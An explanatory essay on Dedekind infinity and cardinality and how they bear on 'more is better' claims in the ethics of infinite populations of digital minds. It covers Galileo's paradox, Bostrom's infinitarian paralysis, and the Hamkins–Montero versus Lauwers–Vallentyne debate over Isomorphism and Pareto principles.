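# Dedekind infinity and whether more is better in infinite populations of digital minds

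## What does it mean for an infinite whole to match one of its parts?

A collection is Dedekind-infinite if its members can be paired one to one with the members of only a part of it. The whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on are Dedekind-infinite because they can be paired with the even numbers alone. No finite collection has this property. The German mathematician Richard Dedekind used it to define the infinite in 1888, and it is now a basic concept in set theory, the branch of mathematics that studies collections.

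This kind of matching also causes trouble in population ethics, which studies how the goodness of an outcome depends on who exists and how well they live. A common idea in the field is that more good lives make a better outcome. When populations are finite, we can tell which has more lives by counting. But suppose the future holds infinitely many digital minds (minds that run on computers), and one more is added. The enlarged population can be paired exactly with the original, with nobody left over on either side, so it is no longer obvious that there are more minds than before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity* (2021) describes the ethics of infinite populations as a lively topic that seems to pose special problems for consequentialism (roughly, the view that the rightness of an act depends on how good its results are).

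People disagree about how much the pairing proves about value, but the mathematics behind it is uncontroversial and requires few concepts.

### Sets, parts and matchings

A set is a collection determined entirely by its members. Listing the members in a different order or describing them in different words leaves the set the same, but replacing one of them gives a different set. One set is a part of another if every member of the first also belongs to the second. Every set is therefore a part of itself, so mathematicians use "proper part" (or "proper subset") for a part that leaves out at least one member.

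A one-to-one matching, or bijection, between two sets pairs each member of the first with a different member of the second and leaves none of the second unpaired. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the fingers of a normal hand and the toes of a normal foot. Someone who cannot count to five can still check this matching by touching each finger to a different toe.

Two sets match if there is *some* way to pair their members one-to-one with none left over. With finite sets, it doesn't matter which pairing we try. If one way of giving each finger its own toe uses every toe, so does every other way. With infinite sets, one pairing may leave members over while another pairing of the same two sets leaves none, so a failed attempt at pairing them does not show that they don't match.

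### Two matchings with numbered minds

An infinite population could have one mind for each positive whole number. The numbers are only labels, so mind 7 need not be older or farther away than mind 6. All the minds except mind 1 form a proper part of this population. The obvious way to match the whole with that part is to pair each mind with itself, but this leaves mind 1 without a partner.

A different pairing matches each mind n in the whole population with mind n + 1 in the smaller one, so mind 1 goes with mind 2, mind 2 with mind 3, and so on. No two minds share a partner, and every mind k in the smaller population is paired with mind k − 1 in the whole. The whole population therefore matches one-to-one with the population that lacks mind 1.

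The same method works even when infinitely many minds are removed. If we pair each mind n with mind 2n, mind 5 goes with mind 10, mind 6 goes with mind 12, and so on. Each mind in the whole population is paired with exactly one even-numbered mind, and no even-numbered mind is left out or used twice. So the whole population also matches the half that remains after every odd-numbered mind is removed.

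| Mind in the whole population | Partner under n + 1 | Partner under 2n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 |
| n | n + 1 | 2n |
| Minds outside the part | mind 1 | all odd-numbered minds |

Reversing these pairings shows how to make room for new members. David Hilbert gave the best-known example in a lecture in the 1920s. A full hotel with rooms 1, 2, 3 and so on can take in a new guest by asking everyone to move up one room, and infinitely many new guests by moving the guest in each room n to room 2n. The example is slightly misleading because it suggests that matching is a process. Two populations match if a pairing rule exists, whether or not anyone carries it out.

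### Dedekind's definition

Dedekind used this property to define the infinite. In current vocabulary, as Joyce (2005) puts it in *Notes on Richard Dedekind’s Was sind und was sollen die Zahlen?*, a set is infinite when it can be matched one to one with a proper subset of itself, and finite otherwise. In a later preface, Dedekind credited Bernard Bolzano and Georg Cantor with pointing out the property before him, but added that neither had tried to use it as the definition of the infinite and build the science of numbers on it. The definition does not refer to numbers or counting, which suited Dedekind because he meant to derive the numbers from it.

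Dedekind proved by induction, adding one member at a time, that no finite collection can be matched one-to-one with only part of itself. Arguing that three minds cannot pair off with two because three is more than two would be circular.

A collection of one mind cannot match a proper part of itself, because its only proper part is empty and contains no partner for that mind. Next, suppose that no collection of a certain finite size matches a proper part of itself. Take a collection T of that size and add one more mind, Ada. Let some rule give each member of the enlarged collection a different partner from that same collection. We must show that every member is then someone's partner, so the rule cannot match the enlarged collection with a proper part of itself.

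If nobody in T has Ada as a partner, then everyone in T has a partner in T, and by the supposition those partners use up all of T. Ada can then only be her own partner, so no one is left over. If instead someone in T, say Ben, has Ada as his partner, then Ada's partner must be in T, because Ben has already taken Ada. If we set Ada aside and give her partner to Ben, everyone in T has a partner in T, again without sharing, so the partners again use up T. When we restore the original partners, they cover both T and Ada. The enlarged collection therefore cannot match a proper part of itself. The result extends from one mind to two, from two to three, and so on to every finite size. It doesn't extend to infinite collections, because adding one mind at a time to a finite collection never makes it infinite.

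If any part of a collection is Dedekind-infinite, the whole collection is too, because we can match that part one-to-one with only some of its own members and pair every other member of the collection with itself. A future population of a few billion humans and an endless list of digital minds is therefore Dedekind-infinite.

Dedekind's definition leaves open whether any infinite sets exist. He thought he could prove that they do, using his own realm of thoughts as the example. For any thought s, there is also the thought that s can be an object of thought. This rule pairs all his possible objects of thought with only some of them, because others, such as his own ego, are not thoughts of that kind. Joyce finds no mathematical merit in the argument and holds that the existence of infinite sets should be an axiom. Modern set theory treats it as one, but we can't infer from that axiom how many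 minds the future contains.

### Cardinality, and more than one infinity

Matching behaves as "same size" should. Every set matches itself. If A matches B, then B matches A. If A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C, because each member of A can be paired with its partner's partner in C. So matching sorts all sets into classes, and cardinality is the measure of size on which two sets are equal exactly when they match. For a finite set, cardinality is the number of members.

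A set is countably infinite if its members can be matched one-to-one with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, so that one endless list includes every member at some finite position. The even numbers are countably infinite, and so are the integers, since the list 0, 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on reaches each of them. Cantor called this cardinality aleph-null, written ℵ₀. Wenmackers (2024), in *On the limits of comparing subset sizes within ℕ*, observes that cardinality is as sensitive as possible for finite sets, where adding or removing one member changes it, and as coarse as possible for infinite sets of whole numbers, which all have the same cardinality. If we remove the first trillion minds from the numbered population, or all but every trillionth mind, the cardinality of what remains is still ℵ₀.

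Standard set theory includes the axiom of choice, which allows one to pick a member from each of infinitely many sets without a rule for picking. Without that axiom, some sets may be infinite in the ordinary sense and yet match no proper part of themselves. Countably infinite sets always match a proper part of themselves, since the rule n to n + 1 works on any infinite list and requires no choices.

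Not all infinite sets match one another. One set has a larger cardinality than another if the second matches a part of the first but the first matches no part of the second. Cantor proved that every set has a smaller cardinality than the set of all its parts. Suppose someone claims to have paired each of the numbered minds with a committee of those minds, leaving no possible committee out, not even the infinite ones or the empty one. One possible committee consists of exactly those minds that do not sit on the committee they are paired with. If some mind were paired with this committee, that mind would sit on it if and only if it didn't, which is impossible, so the pairing left this committee out. The same argument works for any set, so there is no largest infinite cardinality, though there is a smallest. Adding enough minds to an infinite population can therefore raise its cardinality, but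 adding finitely or countably many never does.

### Galileo's squares and the clash of two principles

This puzzle is much older than Dedekind. In Galileo's dialogue *Two New Sciences* (1638), Simplicio objects that a long line must contain more points than a short one, though each contains infinitely many, and says he cannot comprehend something greater than infinity. Salviati, who speaks for Galileo, replies with the square numbers 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. Many numbers are not squares, so there must be more numbers than squares. Squares also become rarer among larger numbers, making up a tenth of the numbers up to 100, a hundredth of those up to 10,000 and a thousandth of those up to a million. But pairing each number n with its square n² uses every number and every square exactly once, so there are as many squares as numbers. Salviati concludes that "equal", "greater" and "less" apply only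 to finite quantities.

Massas (2024), in *A New Way Out of Galileo’s Paradox*, sets out the two principles that collide here. In plain words they are:

- **The matching principle:** two collections are equal in size if and only if a one-to-one matching between them exists.
- **The part-whole principle:** a whole is larger than any of its proper parts.

The two principles never conflict for finite collections because, by the argument about Ada and Ben, a finite whole never matches its proper part. But as Wenmackers notes, Dedekind's definition ensures that a version of Galileo's paradox arises for any infinite set. Anyone who wants to talk about the sizes of infinite sets therefore has to give up at least one of the principles.

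Cantor kept the matching principle, as most of mathematics has since, and said that a collection and a part of it can have the same cardinal number without contradiction. Parker, in *Philosophical Method and Galileo's Paradox of Infinity*, thinks Cantor dismissed the contradiction too quickly. People learn about number from finite collections, where both principles hold, so both become part of a single everyday concept, which becomes contradictory when applied to infinite collections. On this account, Galileo was right about the concept he had, and Cantor avoided the contradiction only by dropping the part-whole principle. Around 1346, Gregory of Rimini had already distinguished two senses of "larger", one for each principle, although he regarded the matching sense as the proper one. Kurt Gödel defended the opposing view that Cantor's way of extending number to the infinite was the only one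 possible. That view is hard to maintain now that mathematicians have built consistent measures that keep the part-whole principle, such as the "numerosity" in *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), which is always lower for a proper part than for its whole.

Parker does not object to cardinality as a tool, and calls it particularly elegant and useful, but his reading separates a theorem from an interpretation. It is a theorem that the numbered minds match the numbered minds without mind 1. The conclusion that the two populations contain *equally many* minds also requires the matching principle, which someone can reject for infinite sets without disputing the mathematics. Even though the populations match, the first still contains everyone in the second, plus mind 1.

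The part-whole principle also has a weakness, since it rarely applies. It ranks two collections only if one contains the other, so it cannot rank the odd-numbered minds against the even-numbered ones, or one future against another with no inhabitants in common.

### Worlds, welfare and digital minds

Applying these ideas to ethics requires a few more terms. A *world* is one complete way everything could turn out, including everyone who ever exists and how well their lives go. A *welfare level* is a number for how good a life is for whoever lives it. Zero is neutral, positive levels are good, and negative levels are bad.

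A *location of value* is whatever welfare is assigned to when someone compares worlds. Minds are the natural choice, but times or regions of space can also serve as locations, and the choice affects which set Dedekind's test applies to. Suppose a world contains only one digital mind, which runs forever and has a good day every day. The world has one location if locations are minds, but infinitely many if they are days. Those days match one-to-one with the days left after deleting the first.

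A *digital mind* is a mind that runs on a computer. The argument assumes that its life can go well or badly, since otherwise there would be no welfare to compare. The mathematics does not show whether any computer will ever host such a mind.

In the first of two worlds, minds 1, 2, 3 and so on all live at welfare level 5. The second is the same except that mind 1 never exists. The rule n to n + 1 matches the two populations and pairs every life with an equally good one. But a matching of minds need not preserve welfare. If the odd-numbered minds live at level 5 and the even-numbered ones at level 1, the same rule pairs every life with one at the other level. A different rule, which matches each odd-numbered mind with the next odd-numbered mind and each even-numbered mind with itself, pairs equally good lives. If mind 1 alone had lived at level 9, the populations would still match mind for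 mind, but no rule could pair every life with an equally good one, because only the first world would contain a life at level 9.

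## Which "more is better" claims does the matching defeat?

The world of minds 1, 2, 3 and so on matches the same world without mind 1, so counting gives both worlds the same number of minds. Whether that threatens the idea that more good lives make a better world depends on what someone means by the idea. It could be any of four claims:

- **Counting:** a world with a greater number of good lives is better, other things being equal.
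- **Totalling:** a world with a greater total of welfare is better.
- **Adding:** one world is better than another if it contains everyone in the other, at the same welfare levels, plus some extra minds with good lives.
- **Raising:** if the same minds exist in two worlds, and some are better off in the first and none worse off, the first is better.

Philosophers have discussed all four claims. Grover (1999), in *Mere addition and the best of all possible worlds*, examines an argument that uses the counting claim. The argument is that no world is the best possible, because however many worthwhile lives a world contains, another contains more and is better, other things being equal. Total utilitarians accept the totalling claim. Climenhaga (2018), in *Infinite Value and the Best of All Possible Worlds*, credits a version of the adding claim to the philosopher Bradley Monton. The raising claim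 is usually known as Strong Pareto, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, argues that any ethical ranking of infinite worlds should respect a principle of this kind.

### Ten minds

The differences between these claims don't show up in finite populations. Suppose a world contains ten minds, each at welfare level 1. If we delete mind 1, nine minds remain, with a total welfare of 9. If we keep only the even-numbered minds, five remain, with a total of 5. The counting, totalling and adding claims all rank the original world above both of these. The raising claim doesn't apply, because the worlds contain different minds.

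If the same ten minds are each raised to level 2, the total rises from 10 to 20, and the totalling and raising claims both imply that the change is better. The counting and adding claims don't apply, since nobody has joined the population. So wherever two of the claims apply to these worlds, they agree.

Adding a positive amount to a finite total always increases it, so anyone who accepts the totalling claim for finite worlds must also accept the adding and raising claims for them. The counting claim needs its "other things being equal" clause, because four lives at level 1 outnumber three lives at level 10 but have a much smaller total.

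### The same worlds with infinitely many minds

We can make the same three comparisons with a "full world", where the list of minds goes on forever and each mind is at level 1.

| World compared with the full world | Number of minds | Total welfare | Better world by the adding claim | Better world by the raising claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind 1 missing | Same | Same | Full world | Does not apply |
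| Only even-numbered minds | Same | Same | Full world | Does not apply |
| All minds at level 2 | Same | Same | Does not apply | World at level 2 |

The counting and totalling claims no longer favour any of these worlds over another, though the matching has not made them false. They apply only when one world has a greater number or a greater total, and here neither does. To conclude that the worlds are *equally good*, we must also assume that worlds with equal totals are always equal in value. In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023) describe a view that includes this assumption, which they call naive risk-neutral totalism. It ranks all worlds by their totals, even when the totals are infinite. They object that this view makes a world with everyone at level 2 only as good as one with the same minds at level 1, when nearly everyone would agree that the first is better.

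Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics* (2011) gives a version of this example in which one immortal person has either one or two units of well-being every day. Most people would prefer the life with two. Bostrom finds it plausible that the ranking stays the same if each number is instead the lifetime well-being of one of infinitely many people.

The adding claim still works because it uses "more" in the part-whole sense, in which, in Climenhaga's phrase, the larger collection has all of the other's members *and then some*. But a single extra mind can stop the claim from applying. If a new mind, Zoe, joins the even-numbered minds, the full world no longer contains everyone in the other world, so we can no longer use the adding claim to compare the two worlds.

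### Infinity plus one, and twice infinity

To add two cardinal numbers, we combine two collections of those sizes that have no members in common and find the size of the result. Hilbert's full hotel has room for one more guest, so ℵ₀ + 1 = ℵ₀. It also has room for another endless list of guests, so ℵ₀ + ℵ₀ = ℵ₀.

The same arithmetic applies to welfare if we treat a life at level 2 as two units and a life at level 1 as one. Mind 1's two units in the improved world match the single units of minds 1 and 2 in the full world, and in general mind n's two units match those of minds 2n − 1 and 2n. No unit is left over in either world, so doubling everyone's welfare does not increase the number of units.

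Doubling the population has no effect either. The forum post *Change the labels, undo infinitely good improvements* describes an infinite population of equally happy people who each make a copy of themselves. This doubles the number of people at that level of happiness, but there were already infinitely many. Digital minds could perhaps do this literally, by running a second copy of each program.

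Ordinary summation gives the same answer without cardinal numbers. The running totals of 1 + 1 + 1 + … and 2 + 2 + 2 + … both eventually pass every finite number, so mathematicians assign +∞ to each sum. *Evaluating the Infinite* points out that the standard number system for such sums has only one positive infinite value, which makes all infinitely valuable things equal.

But an infinite population doesn't always have an infinite total. Suppose the minds live at welfare levels 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, which add up to 2. Because the population is Dedekind-infinite, removing mind 1 doesn't change the number of minds, but it does lower their total welfare to 1. The total is finite only if the levels shrink quickly enough. The levels 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also approach zero, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that their running total eventually exceeds every finite bound.

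### Why infinite good minus infinite bad has no value

Subtraction causes a worse problem. If we start with ℵ₀ minds and take away all of them, none remain. If we take away all except the first seven, seven remain. If we take away only the odd-numbered ones, ℵ₀ remain. In each case we have subtracted ℵ₀ from ℵ₀, so the subtraction has no single answer.

Algebra leads to the same conclusion. Since ℵ₀ + 1 = ℵ₀ + 0, 1 would equal 0 if we could subtract ℵ₀ from both sides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Infinity* notes that cardinal numbers lack additive inverses, numbers we could add to them to get zero.

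This matters as soon as a world contains both good and bad lives. Bostrom shows that if infinitely many minds are at level 1 and infinitely many are at level −1, the total depends on how we group them. Groups of two good lives and one bad one are each worth 1, so the sum is positively infinite. Groups of one good life and two bad ones are each worth −1, so the sum is negatively infinite. We can also get a finite total, such as 3, by setting aside three good lives and pairing each remaining good life with a bad one. Each of these groupings includes every mind exactly once. The last one works because the good lives still match the bad ones after three are set aside.

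The net total of such a world is therefore undefined, not zero. Wilkinson observes in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* that one undefined sum is no greater than another, so a theory that relies on these sums seems to make the worlds incomparable. When all the lives are good, naive totalism gives every world in the table the same total and ranks them as equally good. Neither result lets us say that saving someone makes the world better.

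### Infinitarian paralysis

Bostrom turns this into a general challenge to moral theories. He calls a world *canonically infinite* if, for some fixed amount ε greater than zero, it contains infinitely many things with a value of at least ε and infinitely many with a value of −ε or lower. The things could be lives, experiences or whole societies. The fixed amount rules out cases where the values shrink away to nothing, as in the series 1, ½, ¼. His argument then goes roughly as follows:

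1. The value of a world is the sum of the values of its parts. Bostrom calls this aggregationism.
2. A canonically infinite world therefore contains an infinite amount of good and an infinite amount of bad.
3. People can do only a finite amount of good or bad.
4. Adding a finite amount to an infinite one, or subtracting it, leaves the infinite amount unchanged.
5. So nothing anyone does changes the total amount of good or the total amount of bad.
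6. Whether an act is right depends on whether its consequences increase or decrease value. This is consequentialism.
7. So it makes no ethical difference what anyone does.

Suppose an engineer in such a world can raise a billion suffering digital minds from level −1 to level 1. If she does, infinitely many minds still suffer and infinitely many still flourish. By the argument above, it doesn't matter whether she helps them. Bostrom uses the example of causing or preventing another holocaust. He calls the problem *infinitarian paralysis* and says that any theory that makes us indifferent to such a choice must be rejected.

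This problem arises even if the engineer doesn't believe that her world is infinite. Under standard decision theory, people should maximise expected value, which weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability. Any positive probability multiplied by an infinite value is still infinite. So if she gives even a one-in-a-million chance to the world being canonically infinite, the expected amounts of good and bad are both infinite whatever she does. Bostrom considers several changes to the decision rule, but finds that they all have serious drawbacks.

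Bostrom argues that aggregationists can't just deny that anything has infinite value. They don't get to choose how much value an infinite world has, because they have already agreed to add up the values of its parts. The infinite total follows from that. By contrast, someone facing Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal life in heaven outweighs any finite cost, can reply that they don't want heaven infinitely much.

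The threat extends beyond classical utilitarians, who aim to maximise pleasure and minimise pain. Utilitarians who also value beauty, virtue or satisfied preferences face it too, because a canonically infinite world could contain infinite amounts of these. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, face it as well.

Averaging doesn't help the engineer either. If we average over the first n minds, a finite improvement worth b units adds at most b/n to the average, which shrinks to zero as n grows. The limiting average would rise if everyone moved from level 1 to level 2, but changing only finitely many minds would not affect it.

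Some moral theories combine promoting welfare with special duties to particular people, or with rules against acts such as killing. Bostrom argues that the welfare-maximising part of these theories stops working, and that the other parts may or may not still give sensible guidance. He also considers G. E. Moore's view that value belongs to "organic unities", wholes that can be worth more or less than the sum of their parts. If these wholes are the size of societies, there may be infinitely many of them. If the only relevant whole is the universe, it is unclear that anyone could change its value by altering the tiny part they can reach. Paralysis requires both aggregationism and consequentialism, so a theory that completely rejects either one escapes this argument.

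A less drastic response is to accept that the value of a world depends on the values of its parts, but deny that we must work out a total for each world before comparing them. The first step of the argument combines these two claims. Rubio (2019), in *In Defense of No Best World*, prefers to subtract the value of each thing in one world from its value in the other and then add up the differences. In the engineer's case, a billion minds each gain two levels and everyone else stays the same, so the differences add up to two billion. This finite sum favours helping, even though neither world has a defined total. Tarsney and Wilkinson report that almost every proposal for extending impartial, additive theories to infinite worlds supports comparisons of this kind.

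### What counting can still rank

Counting still separates finite populations from infinite ones. A world with infinitely many minds at level 1 has more good lives than a world with a trillion minds at level 1, and a greater total. Its total would be greater even if each of the trillion minds lived at level 1,000,000, since a trillion times a million is finite.

Counting can also show that some infinite populations are larger than others. ℵ₁ is the next infinite cardinality after ℵ₀, and Climenhaga holds that a world with ℵ₁ valuable locations is more valuable than a world with ℵ₀. Rubio uses a similar idea to argue that there is no best possible world, because however many copies of good universes a world contains, another could contain a larger infinite number and would therefore be better.

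This probably doesn't help much with digital minds. Wilkinson points out that an experience of pleasure in a brain takes up some space and lasts for some time, so spacetime can hold only countably many such experiences if each occupies its own region. If we describe points in spacetime by four coordinates, every region with some volume and duration contains a point whose coordinates are all fractions. There are only countably many such points, and regions that don't overlap can't share one. The same limit applies to digital minds if each needs some hardware and running time to itself. In that case, all infinite populations of digital minds have the same cardinality.

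### From equal numbers to equal value

The matching proves that the full world and the world without mind 1 have the same cardinality. To conclude that they are equally good, we must also assume that only the number of minds affects a world's value. Hardly anyone accepts this assumption in general, because it implies that a world of ten minds at level 1 is as good as a world of ten minds at level 2.

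A more plausible premise is that two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of lives at each welfare level, whoever lives them. This would make the full world and the world without mind 1 equally good, which contradicts the adding claim. But it is an ethical premise, so it needs an ethical argument. It also doesn't make the full world equal to the world with everyone at level 2, because the full world has no lives at level 2. That result would require assuming that only total welfare matters.

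The adding and raising claims are also consistent with everything set theory implies about infinite populations. To show this, we give each possible mind a number in each world, equal to its welfare level if it exists there and 0 if it doesn't. We then rank one world above another whenever no mind has a lower number in the first world and at least one mind has a higher number. This ranking satisfies both claims. It puts the full world above both the world without mind 1 and the world of even-numbered minds, and the world with everyone at level 2 above all three.

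This ranking can never go round in a circle and make a world better than itself. Each step from a better world to a worse one lowers at least one mind's number and raises nobody's, so a number that has fallen can never get back to where it started. This holds for populations of any cardinality. For worlds with the same minds, *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) calls this ranking the Pareto preorder and describes it as intuitively impartial.

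The ranking leaves many pairs of worlds unranked, and its consistency doesn't prove that either claim is true. Someone who cares about average welfare will reject the adding claim, since adding a mind at level 1 to ten minds at level 5 lowers the average. But that is a disagreement about what makes a world good, and it would remain if every population were finite.

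## Are two infinite populations equally good if they can be matched one to one?

A one-to-one matching supports a claim about value only with an added premise, such as that only the number of lives at each welfare level matters. *With infinite utility, more needn't be better* (Hamkins and Montero, 2000) defends a general form of this premise. *Infinite Utilitarianism* (Lauwers and Vallentyne, 2004) replies that anyone who ranks finite worlds by adding up welfare should reject it for infinite ones. The two papers share most of their assumptions but disagree about whether only differences in welfare matter.

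### The Isomorphism principle

Under Hamkins and Montero's Isomorphism principle, any world is exactly as good as any isomorphic copy of it. Two worlds are isomorphic if value follows the same pattern across their locations, such as minds or times. Minds have no natural order, so two worlds of minds are isomorphic if some one-to-one matching pairs every life with a life at the same welfare level. Times do have an order, which a matching must preserve. If one moment comes a year before another, its partner must come a year before the other's partner.

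For minds, this amounts to counting the lives at each welfare level separately. Suppose two worlds each have seven lives at level 3, ℵ₀ lives at level 5 and no others. We can match the two groups of seven with each other and the two infinite groups with each other, so the worlds are isomorphic. The matching must preserve welfare levels, so Isomorphism does not imply that a world with everyone at level 1 is as good as a world with everyone at level 2.

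The motive is a kind of impartiality. Suppose one mind has a life at level 9 and another at level 2, and we could swap their levels. Someone who cares equally about both has no reason to prefer either arrangement. On this view, the pattern of welfare matters, not who has which part of it. Total utilitarians already agree about finite worlds, since a swap cannot change the total.

*Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* points out that Permutation Invariance is sometimes called "Isomorphism Invariance", which can be confusing. The condition requires only that the ranking of two worlds stays the same if we rearrange both in the same way. It does not imply the stronger claim that a world is as good as its own rearrangement.

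### Infinite soccer

Hamkins and Montero imagine a soccer team with infinitely many players, all on the field at once. The team has one player for every integer k, whether positive, negative or zero, and player k has a talent level of k. Each player is equally good in every position. A trainer offers to raise every player's talent by one unit, and the coach must decide whether to hire her.

| Player | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
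|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A (before training) | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
| Team A′ (after training) | … | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … |

Hamkins and Montero think the training achieves nothing. Player 0 now has the talent player 1 used to have, player 1 has the talent player 2 used to have, and so on in both directions. Before the training, the team had exactly one player at each whole-number level, and it still does. Team A′ is therefore isomorphic to team A.

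The raising claim, or Strong Pareto, implies the opposite. So does a weaker principle, Weak Pareto, which says only that if two worlds have the same locations and *every* location has more value in the first, the first is better. Hamkins and Montero reject even Weak Pareto for infinite worlds.

We can replace the players with digital minds and talent with welfare. If a software update then makes every mind's life one unit better, Isomorphism implies that the world is no better. *Change the labels, undo infinitely good improvements*, a defence of the pattern view, adds that taking one unit away from everyone also leaves this pattern unchanged. So the world is equally good whether every mind gains a unit or loses one. If the welfare levels are …, ¼, ½, 1, 2, 4, …, doubling everyone's welfare doesn't make the world better either.

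Putting limits on welfare rules out some of these cases. If welfare has an upper bound and everyone gains at least a fixed amount, the top of the range moves up, so the pattern must change. But if the gains have no fixed minimum, the pattern can stay the same. The post gives the levels …, ⅛, ¼, ½, 1, 3⁄2, 7⁄4, 15⁄8, …, which all lie between 0 and 2. If everyone moves up to the next level, the population has the same set of levels as before.

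Isomorphism causes trouble even without a special list of levels. Suppose the engineer's world has infinitely many minds at level 1, infinitely many at level −1 and no others. If she raises a billion of the suffering minds to level 1, each level still has ℵ₀ minds, so Isomorphism implies that she has not made the world better. Bostrom's paralysis therefore arises even if we don't try to add up infinite totals.

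One reader of the post objected that relabelling changes nothing outside the mind of the person doing it, while each of the infinitely many people would report being better off. "Relabelling" could mean two things here. If it means giving the same minds new names, it changes no one's welfare, so it doesn't undo the update, and the mind that used to be called 0 still has a better life. If it means exchanging welfare levels between minds, it does restore the original levels. But the claim that this exchange leaves the world equally good is Isomorphism itself, so it can't be used to argue for Isomorphism.

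### Players and positions

Lauwers and Vallentyne first question what the soccer example tests. A world can be better for every person but worse at every time, so Weak Pareto gives no definite answer until we decide which locations are the basic bearers of value.

In *Infinite utility*, Jonsson (2021) adapts an example from James Cain in which a world is better for each person, but worse in each period, than a world where everyone is always at zero. One person is born in each period and lives for two periods. The first has welfare of −2 and then 4, the second −8 and then 16, the third −32 and then 64, and so on. Every life has a positive total, but the total in every period is negative because each new person's bad start outweighs the previous person's good ending.

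Lauwers and Vallentyne suggest that the basic locations for a soccer team are positions, not players. Suppose each player improves by one unit and then moves to the position of the player who used to be one unit better. Every position now has a player with the same talent as before. They agree that this team has not improved, and Weak Pareto, applied to positions, does not imply that it has. This may explain why Hamkins and Montero's verdict sounds reasonable.

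But if the players stay where they are, every position gains a unit of talent. Weak Pareto then implies that the team is better, and Isomorphism implies that it isn't, so the two principles conflict.

The same distinction applies to digital minds. Suppose each mind runs on its own server. An update raises every mind's welfare by one unit, and the minds then move between servers so that each server hosts the same level of welfare as before. If servers were the basic locations, nothing would have improved. But it is hard to see why a mind's gain should matter less because the mind has moved. Lauwers and Vallentyne take people to be the natural locations in ethics, and on that view the move makes no difference. The choice of locations matters, though, because, as Wilkinson (2020) notes in *Infinite aggregation*, a theory cannot include both the claim that worlds get better when every region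 of space and time gains and the claim that they get better when every person gains.

### From a team of beginners to Zero Independence

Lauwers and Vallentyne's main argument is for people who rank finite worlds by their totals. It is not meant to persuade egalitarians, for example, who reject adding up welfare even in the finite case. It assumes a countable infinity of locations, each with a finite value, and *transitivity*: if one world is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, the first is at least as good as the third. It doesn't assume that we can compare every pair of worlds. Hamkins and Montero also accept two further principles:

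- **Sum:** if two worlds both have finite totals, the first is at least as good as the second exactly when its total is at least as great.
- **Loose Pareto:** if two worlds have the same locations, and each location has at least as much value in the first, then the first is at least as good.

Sum applies only to worlds whose welfare has a total. Since minds have no natural order, that total must be the same in whatever order we add their welfare. The series ½ − ⅓ + ¼ − ⅕ + … approaches about 0.307 in this order, but if we take the positive terms faster than the negative ones, the running total can grow without limit. A world of minds at these welfare levels therefore has no total, and Sum does not apply to it.

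Now imagine an infinite team of beginners, each with a talent level of 0. A trainer improves the team in four stages, and every player keeps the same position throughout.

| Team | Talent at position 0 | Talent at every other position | Total talent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Team B′ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Team B″ | 1 | 1 | Infinite |
| Team B* | 2 | 1 | Infinite |
| Team B** | 2 | 2 | Infinite |

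B′ is better than B by Sum, because its total is 1 and B's is 0. B″ is at least as good as B′ by Loose Pareto, because no position has a lower value in B″ than in B′. By transitivity, B″ is better than B. So in at least one case, adding a unit at every position makes an infinite team better, and Hamkins and Montero have to agree. This doesn't yet conflict with Isomorphism, since B and B″ have different patterns.

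The next two stages repeat the first two. The trainer adds one unit at position 0 to get B*, and then one unit everywhere else to get B**. It seems that B* and B** should both be better than B″, just as B′ and B″ were better than B. But all three totals are now infinite, so Sum does not apply. Loose Pareto implies only that B* and B** are at least as good as B″.

Lauwers and Vallentyne fill this gap with a principle they call Zero Independence. To *add* two worlds with the same locations, we add their values at each location. Subtraction works the same way. The principle is then:

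- **Zero Independence:** if U, V and W have the same locations, U is at least as good as V exactly when U + W is at least as good as V + W.

Suppose W is V with all its signs reversed. Then U + W lists the differences between U and V, and V + W is zero everywhere. So by Zero Independence, we can compare U with V by comparing their differences with a world of zeros. Zero Independence doesn't rank any two worlds by itself, but it lets us extend a ranking from a pair of worlds with finite totals to a pair without them. The difference between B* and B″ is one unit at position 0 and zero elsewhere, which is B′. Since B′ is better than B, B* is better than B″.

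For the original soccer team, the difference between A′ and A is one unit at every position, which is B″. We already know B″ is better than a team of zeros, so A′ is better than A. But Isomorphism implies that they are equally good. Anyone who accepts transitivity, Sum and Loose Pareto must therefore give up either Isomorphism or Zero Independence.

### The theorem

Lauwers and Vallentyne generalise this result in their Theorem 1, where they state that transitivity, Sum, Loose Pareto and Zero Independence together entail Strong Pareto. They omit the proof, but it uses the same reasoning as the example.

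Suppose U has at least as much value as V at every location, and d more units at one location, where d is greater than zero.

1. Let D be the list of differences, U − V. None of its values are negative, and one of them is d.
2. Let E be a world with d at that one location and zero everywhere else. Its total is d, so by Sum it is better than a world of zeros.
3. D has at least as much value as E at every location, so by Loose Pareto it is at least as good as E.
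4. By transitivity, D is better than the world of zeros.
5. Adding V to both worlds turns D into U and the world of zeros into V. By Zero Independence, U is better than V.

This matters because none of the premises simply assumes that improving an infinite world makes it better. Sum covers only worlds with finite totals, and Loose Pareto is consistent with improvements counting for nothing. The same four principles also lead to a fuller rule for weighing gains against losses, which Lauwers and Vallentyne call Differential Betterness.

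### Why accept Zero Independence?

For finite worlds, comparing totals gives the same result as adding up differences. If two minds have levels 6 and 4 in one world and 5 and 2 in another, we can compare the totals, 10 and 7, or add the differences, 1 and 2, to get 3. Lauwers and Vallentyne infer that additive theories do not require totals. Rubio's method of adding up differences fits Zero Independence, because adding W to both worlds leaves every difference unchanged.

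Zero Independence also means that we can choose each location's zero point separately. Suppose a mind has a level of 10 in U and 5 in V. If we raise that mind's zero point by three units, the levels become 7 and 2, but the mind is still five units better off in U. Lauwers and Vallentyne argue that this change should not affect how an additive theory ranks the two worlds.

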